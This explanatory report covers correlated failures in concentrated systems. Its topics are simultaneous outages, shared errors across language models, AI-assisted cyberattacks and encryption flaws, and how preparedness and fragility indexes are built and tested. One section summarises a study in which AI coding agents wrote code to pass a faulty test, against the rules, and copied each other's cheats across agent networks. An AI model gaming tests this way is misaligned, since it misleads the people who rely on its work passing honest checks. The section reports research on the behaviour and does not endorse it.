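| 12 November | Microsoft 365 | Software bug dating from July | About 24 hours; 74 countries and territories |
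| 13 November | US air traffic control network | Overloaded routers | 12,462 cancelled flights |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Software bug | Much of the day; some customers of other banks too |

Kerravala counts six outages in the six days from 12 November. Each one caused many failures at once. At Microsoft, for example, safeguards meant to contain problems within a region failed, and the fault spread worldwide. The six outages had unrelated causes, so they aren't evidence that these companies tend to fail together.

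Uptime, the usual measure of reliability, doesn't show whether services fail together. If every bank in a country is down for nine hours a year, average uptime is the same whether the banks fail on different days or all at once, but in the second case nobody can switch to a card from another bank. A measure of synchrony would have to record how many essential services stopped together, how many people lost them and for how long.

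None of the causes in the table involved AI, so these cases show the danger of concentration in general. AI services have outages too, and Haranas lists several that affected Anthropic's Claude in August. As more organisations build their work around a few models, each outage will stop more work.

### Different models, same mistakes

Using several AI models would provide good redundancy if they made different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

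The 33% benchmark is a little low, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and a mistake in the answer key causes all the best models to be marked wrong on the same question. Better models also make fewer mistakes, so two good models may fail together less often than two poor ones, even though a larger share of their errors coincide.

AI forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. By the formula used for the Brazilian groups, averaging three such forecasters is about as good as averaging 1.2 independent ones. Correlations between human forecasters' errors are typically 0.1 to 0.3, and at 0.2 three people would be equivalent to 2.1 independent forecasters. But part of the models' correlation is unavoidable, because even ideal forecasters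 can't know whether an uncertain event will happen. If two of them both gave an event a 30% chance, their errors would be identical.

The same thing happens with code. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that when Nogueira and colleagues gave 224 programming problems to twelve models, different models' programs failed the same tests far more often than they would by chance. Taking a majority vote among five programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently. Hard problems may explain much of this, but a backup is still less useful if it tends to fail on the same hard problems as the system it backs up.

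Correlated errors can also mean that the same people lose out everywhere. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, 20 employers each picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. Around 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with the 0.3% expected if the rankings had been independent. All the employers were filling the same job, so some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit for it.

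Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that people condemn shared algorithms too quickly by comparing them to single-crop farming. They doubt that sharing an algorithm makes anyone more likely to be shut out everywhere. Their objection is fair for hiring and lending, where a shared algorithm may be better than the judgement it replaces. The comparison with crops is stronger where the timing of mistakes matters. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) studies AI agents in financial markets, where each agent's actions change the conditions the others respond to. If many agents misread the same news and sell, the price falls, which can prompt them to sell more.

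### One cheat among 256 agents

AI agents can also fail together by copying each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code failed. The rules forbade writing code just to pass that test. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time, compared with 94% of agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record.

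Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, all using the same OpenAI model. Each agent could see the previous round's code from six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Catching cheats didn't stop agents from copying them. In a separate experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who saw a cheat still cheated, because even a rejected cheat shows other agents how to pass the test. Warnings from honest agents worked better, and in the networks they kept cheating to 12% instead of 30%.

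When the agents in the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rules, so the cheating didn't last in the networks. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in the experiments, so mixing models from different companies might slow the spread, though these networks contained only one model. Choosing which model to add would also be hard, because Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model.

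### A flaw in everyone's encryption

Most of the internet depends on a handful of encryption methods. Sharing them makes sense because two computers need a common method to communicate privately, and experts can examine only a few methods thoroughly. But one mathematical discovery can weaken the protection of banks, hospitals and phones at the same time.

On 2 December 2026, three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. They said in a joint statement on the website of NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that NSA also told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption, which is designed to resist future quantum computers.

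Two days later, the agencies still hadn't named the affected methods. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that security specialists were speculating about a widely used type of elliptic-curve encryption. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026), experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) nevertheless called the discovery new and valid. Both could be right if the discovery shows that a method is weaker than experts had believed but still very hard to break.

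Sharing a few systems also makes repairs easier. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that about 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection. People with automatic updates will get this protection without doing anything. A country with hundreds of incompatible systems would have to fix them one by one.

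However, if everyone upgrades in a hurry, the upgrades could fail together too. Soghoian fears a repeat of the Y2K bug fix without the years of planning and testing, and warns that such a rush could take important systems offline. The NCSC has kept its deadline for the highest-priority systems at the end of 2030, which leaves time to upgrade in stages.

NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) recommends a form of modularity that lets engineers replace an encryption method without rebuilding everything around it. Many websites also use redundancy, combining an older method with a post-quantum one so that an attacker has to break both. This adds only about a kilobyte in each direction when a connection opens.

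### AI in attack and defence

AI companies reported the encryption flaws to the government, which is much better than criminals finding them first. AI is also helping to repair ordinary software. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, received fixes for more than a thousand flaws in one month.

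Attackers also benefit from AI. On 24 November 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). None of the weaknesses involved were new, the tools were easy to detect, and good security practice could have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

That is reassuring about the defences but less so about the organisations that neglect them. Suppose 1,000 companies have each left an old password exposed. If attackers find 20 of them a month, finding them all would take more than four years, and many of the companies will fix the problem first. If AI lets them find all 1,000 in a week, the incidents will happen together even though no company has become more careless, and there may not be enough specialists to deal with them.

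The reassurance may also soon be out of date, because it concerns attacks that had already happened, often with cheap open models. A week later, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that the most advanced models change the risk for every organisation. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two models had just solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, a test with no deliberately planted flaw. The NCSC now wants organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and install security updates within hours. But installing updates this quickly leaves less time to test them, and Apple blamed an internal update for its own outage that November.

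The NCSC hopes that AI agents will eventually find weaknesses and contain attacks in real time, according to Futurescot. For now, one of its technology chiefs expects AI to help attackers more than defenders, because automatic defences aren't mature enough to rely on. If most organisations chose the same defensive model, an attacker who found a way past it could use the same method against all of them.

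Open models, which anyone can download and run, offer some protection against dependence on a few companies. A hospital with one on its own computers could keep working through a provider's outage or bankruptcy. The hospital would be less well protected against a flaw shared by its open model and the provider's model. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) points out that developers often train open models on the outputs of a few leading ones, and argues that the new models can inherit the leading models' exploitable defects. The number of models could therefore rise without an increase in diversity. Before relying on an open model as a backup, the hospital could test it and the provider's model on a few hundred past cases and count how often they made the same mistake.

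## Preparedness, fragility and capacity scores

Governments preparing for many kinds of shock often want a single score for the whole country. A composite index provides one by combining many indicators. Researchers have built such indexes for state fragility and pandemic preparedness, and since 2025 they have been working on a similar measure for the risks of advanced AI.

### Building an index

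To build a score, researchers first choose constructs, the qualities they care about but can't observe directly. For example, *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) uses vulnerability, coping capacity and adaptive capacity. Researchers then pick a measurable proxy for each construct. Because the proxies come in different units, such as hospital beds and percentages, they rescale them to a common range. Finally, they give each proxy a weight and add up the weighted values.

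Suppose an index has two proxies, hospital beds per 1,000 people (with ten beds scoring 100) and the share of government agencies that follow basic cybersecurity rules.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Beds per 1,000 people | 8 | 4 |
| Agencies following the rules | 30% | 60% |
| Beds, rescaled | 80 | 40 |
| Security, rescaled | 30 | 60 |
| Total with equal weights | 55 | 50 |
| Total if security counts double | 46.7 | 53.3 |

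Country A leads if beds and security count equally, and Country B leads if security counts double. B leads whenever beds get less than about 43% of the weight. The right weighting depends on whether the next emergency is an epidemic or a cyberattack, so it can't be determined from these figures.

Rescaling can also reverse the ranking. If a country with 16 beds per 1,000 people joined the index and the researchers raised the top of the scale to 16, A would score 50 for beds and B would score 25. With equal weights, B would lead A by 42.5 to 40, even though neither country's data had changed.

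Using several similar proxies also gives extra weight to what they measure. Adding doctors per 1,000 people as a third proxy would make health two-thirds of the index, even though every proxy would still count equally.

Adding scores lets a strength in one area make up for a weakness in another, which often isn't how emergencies work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how New York's airports reopened fairly quickly after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, but flights were still delayed because road and rail problems kept airline staff from getting to work. Multiplying the scores, as the political stress index does, penalises a country for being weak in one area. In the numerical example above, it would produce a tie, since 80 × 30 and 40 × 60 both equal 2,400.

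### Four variables that forecast instability

Researchers can avoid choosing weights by estimating them from past crises. The Political Instability Task Force, a CIA-funded research group, did this with a model that has only four variables. Jack Goldstone, lead author of the paper on the model, had set out structural-demographic theory two decades earlier.

Goldstone, Bates and colleagues (2010), in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, identified 141 episodes of instability between 1955 and 2003, including civil wars, genocides, collapses of central government and sudden moves away from democracy. They had usable data for 117 episodes and matched each with three randomly chosen countries from the same region that had stayed stable. They looked for differences between the two groups two years before the instability began.

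| Condition | Compared with | Odds of instability |
|---|---|---|
| Partial democracy with factionalism | Full autocracy | 37 times higher |
| Armed conflict in four or more neighbouring countries | Fewer than four | 22 times higher |
| Infant mortality at the 75th percentile | The 25th percentile | 6.6 times higher |
| Severe official discrimination against a minority | No such discrimination | 1.9 times higher |

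Factionalism here means that rival blocs compete for power without compromise, each for its own narrow interests, as in Thailand before its 2006 coup. The estimate of 37 is very uncertain, with a range from 13.5 to 101, but even the low end is large. Goldstone and colleagues tried many other variables and dropped those that didn't noticeably improve the model. They concluded that political institutions predict instability better than economic conditions or demography do. This is striking because Goldstone founded a theory about wages and population.

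The political scientist James Vreeland objected that coders take low-level violence into account when they rate factionalism, so the model partly uses violence to predict violence. Goldstone and colleagues responded by adding separate measures of protest and violence to the model. The effect of regime type barely changed, which suggests that factionalism is more than a record of early fighting.

The model correctly classified 80.3% of the onsets of instability and 81.8% of the stable cases. Onsets made up a quarter of the sample by design but are only 1.9% of all country-years, so most of the model's warnings would be false alarms in practice. It is more useful for identifying the countries most at risk. Of the tenth of the sample it rated riskiest, 87% had an onset two years later. Adjusting for how rare onsets are in practice lowers this to roughly 28%, which is still about fifteen times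 the average risk.

Goldstone and colleagues also tested the model on the years 1995 to 2004, using only data from before each year they were forecasting. *The Future is a Moving Target* (Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues, 2019) found that the model's predictive power varied a good deal over time, peaking in those same years and falling to a relatively poor level in the more recent period. The Arab uprisings of 2011, which broke out in autocracies, explain only part of the decline. Bowlsby and colleagues found similar problems in models of armed conflict and nonviolent uprisings, and concluded that the causes of instability change over time. The link between these conditions and later crises had therefore shifted before today's AI existed, so anyone who blames AI for a future failed forecast will need to rule out the same kind of drift.

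The Fragile States Index, by contrast, weights all its indicators equally. The Fund for Peace, a Washington non-profit, has published it since 2005. Its analysts give each of nearly 180 countries between 0 and 10 points on twelve indicators, including public services, refugees, economic decline and factionalised elites. They then add up the points, so the most fragile possible country would score 120. Factionalised elites can contribute at most 10 of those points, whereas in the Task Force model factionalism can matter more than anything else.

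The twelve scores can help an aid agency see which problems a country has, but their total is less useful for predicting what will happen next. In the 2010 edition, more than a hundred countries ranked as more fragile than Tunisia or Libya, and both had revolutions within a year. This test is a little unfair because the index mainly describes present conditions, and two cases can't show how often it misses. The index's analysts use software to search millions of articles and reports, so a large volume of AI-written news could change a country's scores even if nothing had happened there.

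### Re-testing an index after COVID-19

The Global Health Security Index came out in October 2019, just before the COVID-19 pandemic. It rates 195 countries from 0 to 100 on how well they can prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, and on their health systems, compliance with international norms and risk environment, which includes government effectiveness and social conditions. The United States ranked first with 83.5 and Britain second with 77.9, but both went on to have very high death tolls in the pandemic.

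Early studies made the index look worse than useless. Prasiska, Osei and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Health Security Index and Its Role in Shaping National COVID‑19*, reviewed twenty studies, of which twelve examined mortality. Seven of the twelve linked higher scores with more deaths, three linked them with fewer, and three found no significant link. (One study counts twice because its result reversed during the pandemic.)

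Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, showed how much the date of the test mattered. He compared scores with COVID-19 deaths per person in Britain and 19 EU countries. A correlation of 1 would mean that deaths rose exactly in line with scores, and −1 that they fell exactly in line:

| Date | Correlation between score and deaths per person |
|---|---|
| July 2020 | +0.52 |
| End of 2020 | None |
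| July 2021 | −0.55 |
| End of 2021 | −0.71 |

The same countries, with the same scores, had different results at different points in the pandemic. Bulgaria, Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic had some of the lowest death rates in the first summer and some of the highest a year later. They seemed well protected early on mainly because the virus hadn't yet hit them hard. Vietnam, which several researchers had praised for doing well with a middling score, had fewer than ten new cases on most days until April 2021, but more than 13,000 a day by September.

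However, Goldschmidt also found that GDP per person predicted excess deaths (deaths above the normal number) about as well as the index did, with correlations of −0.71 and −0.69.

Missing data can also produce a misleading result. A well-prepared country tests more people and records more of its dead, which raises its official death toll. In *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024) estimate that official figures up to the end of 2021 included about 75% of COVID-19 deaths in high-income countries but only 9% in sub-Saharan Africa. Suppose the virus killed 100 people per 100,000 in a rich country and 300 per 100,000 in a poor one. At those recording rates, official figures would show 75 deaths per 100,000 in the rich country and 27 in the poor one, so the country with three times the death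 rate would seem to have done far better.

Age causes a similar problem, because rich countries tend to have more old people, who were much more likely to die. After adjusting for national income, Ledesma and colleagues found that countries with higher scores had slightly more reported deaths in the 300 days after their first case, though the difference could easily be chance. When they included estimates of unrecorded deaths, they found no clear link. When they also adjusted for age, each 10% increase in the score went with about 10% fewer deaths, with a range from no effect to 19.5% fewer. At 100 days the link was clearer, with 15.7% fewer deaths.

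Poor outcome data can therefore make a sound index look useless, or even harmful. But the corrected result depends on modelled estimates of how many deaths went unrecorded. The researchers found a link between preparedness and more complete death records using one set of excess-death estimates, but not using those from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*. Two of the researchers also had a stake in the outcome. One works for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which publishes the index, and the other co-wrote its 2021 edition.

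Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, avoided most of the missing data by using only the 59 countries with complete monthly records of deaths from all causes. Across these countries, higher scores went with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, but not in the next three years. The link was weaker when they examined advanced and emerging economies separately, and in most years it was not significant. They suggest that the index mainly reflects the wider capacity that comes with wealth, such as stable institutions and a good health system.

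That is probably right, but splitting the sample also makes a real effect harder to detect, since each group has fewer countries and a narrower range of scores. Ledesma and colleagues split theirs into four income groups and found that higher scores went with fewer deaths in all four, but the uncertainty in each group was too large to rule out no effect. Preparedness may help somewhat beyond what income does, but nobody has shown how much.

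Only two of the index's six categories, early detection and risk environment, had a significant link with lower excess mortality in 2021. Jang and colleagues caution that the categories overlap, so this doesn't prove the other four are useless. But it suggests that a total score that gives a lot of weight to hospitals and treaties could obscure the parts that matter most.

### A framework for risks from advanced AI

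Most safety tests of AI study the model, but the damage someone can do with it also depends on the country where they use it. A model that helps people write malicious software is more dangerous where hospitals run outdated systems. The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework is an attempt to measure that side of the risk. Gandhi and colleagues worked out indicators for two kinds of threat, cyberattacks and attacks with chemical or biological weapons, and tried them on Australia:

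| Construct | What it covers | Some Australian results |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Background conditions that make harm more likely or more severe | 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, against an OECD average of 4.6; cyber incidents at 30.5% of businesses with ten or more staff, against 19.5% |
| Coping capacity | Resources for responding to a shock and recovering right afterwards | 61.1% for health supply chains in the Global Health Security Index; 1.8 million developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code |
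| Adaptive capacity | Longer-term policies that reduce the risk or prepare for it | No requirement to screen orders for synthetic DNA; 15% of government bodies met cybersecurity requirements in 2024 |

Gandhi and colleagues didn't combine these into a score. They couldn't say whether Australia's capacity was good enough, because they had no results for other countries and no definition of adequate resilience. Their firmest findings are a list of things Australia could improve, including medical stockpiles, DNA screening and the government's own cybersecurity. The list is useful even without agreement on how to weight a score.

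Several of the proxies are quite loose. Most people who share code on GitHub have never defended a network, so their number is a poor measure of how many cybersecurity specialists a country has. A high rate of reported cyber incidents could mean that Australian companies suffer more attacks or that they are better at noticing them, the same problem that distorted the COVID-19 comparisons. In one case, Claude graded Australia's planning B− against NATO's standard for chemical and biological defence. Another model might have graded it differently, so an index that includes such grades could change whenever researchers switched models.

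The framework also has gaps. None of its proposed indicators measures how many organisations depend on the same supplier. Gandhi and colleagues do describe the outage of July 2024, when a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike disrupted Australian banks, airlines and police, at a cost of more than A$1 billion. They also left out the risk of people losing control of AI, because they thought its definitions weren't yet clear enough to support indicators.

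Nobody has tested whether countries that do well on these indicators suffer less harm from AI. A test would need many countries, a shock that affects them all, and comparable records of the damage. Records of AI incidents are much less complete than records of deaths, so a country that investigates incidents carefully might at first appear to have the most.

The measures such a framework would count have the same weakness. Bengio and colleagues call current efforts to build resilience to AI "uneven and largely untested". They sort the measures into four groups. Some measures resist a shock, such as screening DNA orders, and some absorb it, such as isolating infected computers. Others help a society recover, such as restoring data from offline backups, or adapt it to later shocks, such as new liability laws. Procedures for responding to cyberattacks are fairly mature, while software that detects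 AI-generated content is still at an early stage. Most of the examples come from experience with older threats, and there is little evidence of how well they work against AI.

Spending is easier to measure than effectiveness but hard to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute set aside up to £4 million for grants to protect societal systems, a tiny sum compared with the $33.9 billion that private investors put into generative AI in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to causes that include technical work on resilience, but the total doesn't show how much will go to resilience.

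### Scoring companies from their documents

*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, August 2026) adapted the framework to companies that deploy AI agents or sell them to others. These companies decide how much an agent may do without permission and whether customers can stop it, and those decisions affect people who never chose to use the product.

Their version has 16 indicators. Four concern vulnerability, such as how widely a company's agents are used and how much freedom they have. Four concern coping, such as whether someone can quickly halt an agent and reverse its mistakes. The other eight concern adaptation, including outside testing and public reports of incidents.

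They tried the indicators on 21 public documents from Microsoft. They searched for 306 keywords, read the matching passages and kept 142 that fitted an indicator. Coverage was good where safety measures are also products that Microsoft sells, such as tools for identifying and monitoring agents, but thin where a commitment could cost the company money or limit its freedom. The documents did not promise an emergency shutdown. For models that reach the highest risk level, they called for "further review and mitigations" rather than an absolute ban on deployment.

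Counting passages would have produced a misleading score. Fifteen passages fitted the indicator for correcting errors, but "remediation" in them generally meant fixing a security problem, not compensating people whom an agent had harmed. Another 23 concerned agents' freedom, which is counted as adding to vulnerability, so more passages there may indicate greater vulnerability. A company that published nothing about its agents' freedom would have no evidence against it on that indicator.

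The method measures what companies disclose. Simons and colleagues acknowledge that they can't verify whether Microsoft carries out the measures it describes, or whether a measure missing from the documents is missing in practice. They haven't yet checked whether two people would classify the same passages in the same way. They also don't know whether companies with better coverage have fewer incidents, though they suggest using incident databases to find out. That comparison would be the most valuable next step, as long as it accounted for differences in how honestly companies report their incidents.

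### AI-written compliance documents

The Global Health Security Index relies heavily on publicly available information, as Prasiska and colleagues note, so it can miss useful work that nobody has published. Like any index that scores documents, it also gives people an incentive to improve the documents, and a government may be able to gain points by publishing a plan that nobody has practised.

AI makes it much easier to raise a preparedness score by writing plans. Suppose an index gives five points for each of 20 emergency plans, and a health ministry has published eight of them, for a score of 40. If four officials need three weeks to write a plan, the missing twelve would take them 36 weeks. With AI, one official might draft all twelve in a week. Publishing them would raise the ministry's score to 100 without any change to its laboratories, stockpiles or staff.

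The plans would also become weaker evidence of preparedness. Officials who write a plan themselves usually have to ask hospitals how many ventilators they have and agree on who will be in charge. Some of the benefit of a plan comes from those conversations, and a ministry using AI could publish a convincing plan without them.

Companies could do the same with the 306 keywords by asking a chatbot to work all of them into a policy. Simons and colleagues guard against this by reading each passage to check whether it contains a real commitment. They suggest that language models could do this classification, which would make it practical to compare hundreds of companies. But a company could then run its draft through a similar model and revise it until it passed, without changing how its agents behave.

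Using AI to write plans can be legitimate. A small country with few lawyers and epidemiologists might get its first decent outbreak plan this way, and officials could then practise it. AI could also help auditors compare a company's promises with its maintenance records and incident logs, if the company gave them access.

Measures of what governments do are harder to game than measures based on documents. Australia is in the top tier of the International Telecommunication Union's cybersecurity index, yet only 15% of its government bodies met the required practices in 2024. The Task Force model is also fairly hard to game with documents, because it uses infant mortality, which publishing a strategy doesn't reduce. A government could still falsify the figures.

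An index of preparedness could include unannounced drills, such as asking a hospital to restore its patient records from a backup. Hospitals that rehearsed just to get a good score would still get better at restoring records. Drills cost more than reading documents, so it would make sense to test a random sample. By testing 50 hospitals out of 1,000, researchers could estimate the share that can restore their records in a day, accurate to about 14 percentage points either way.
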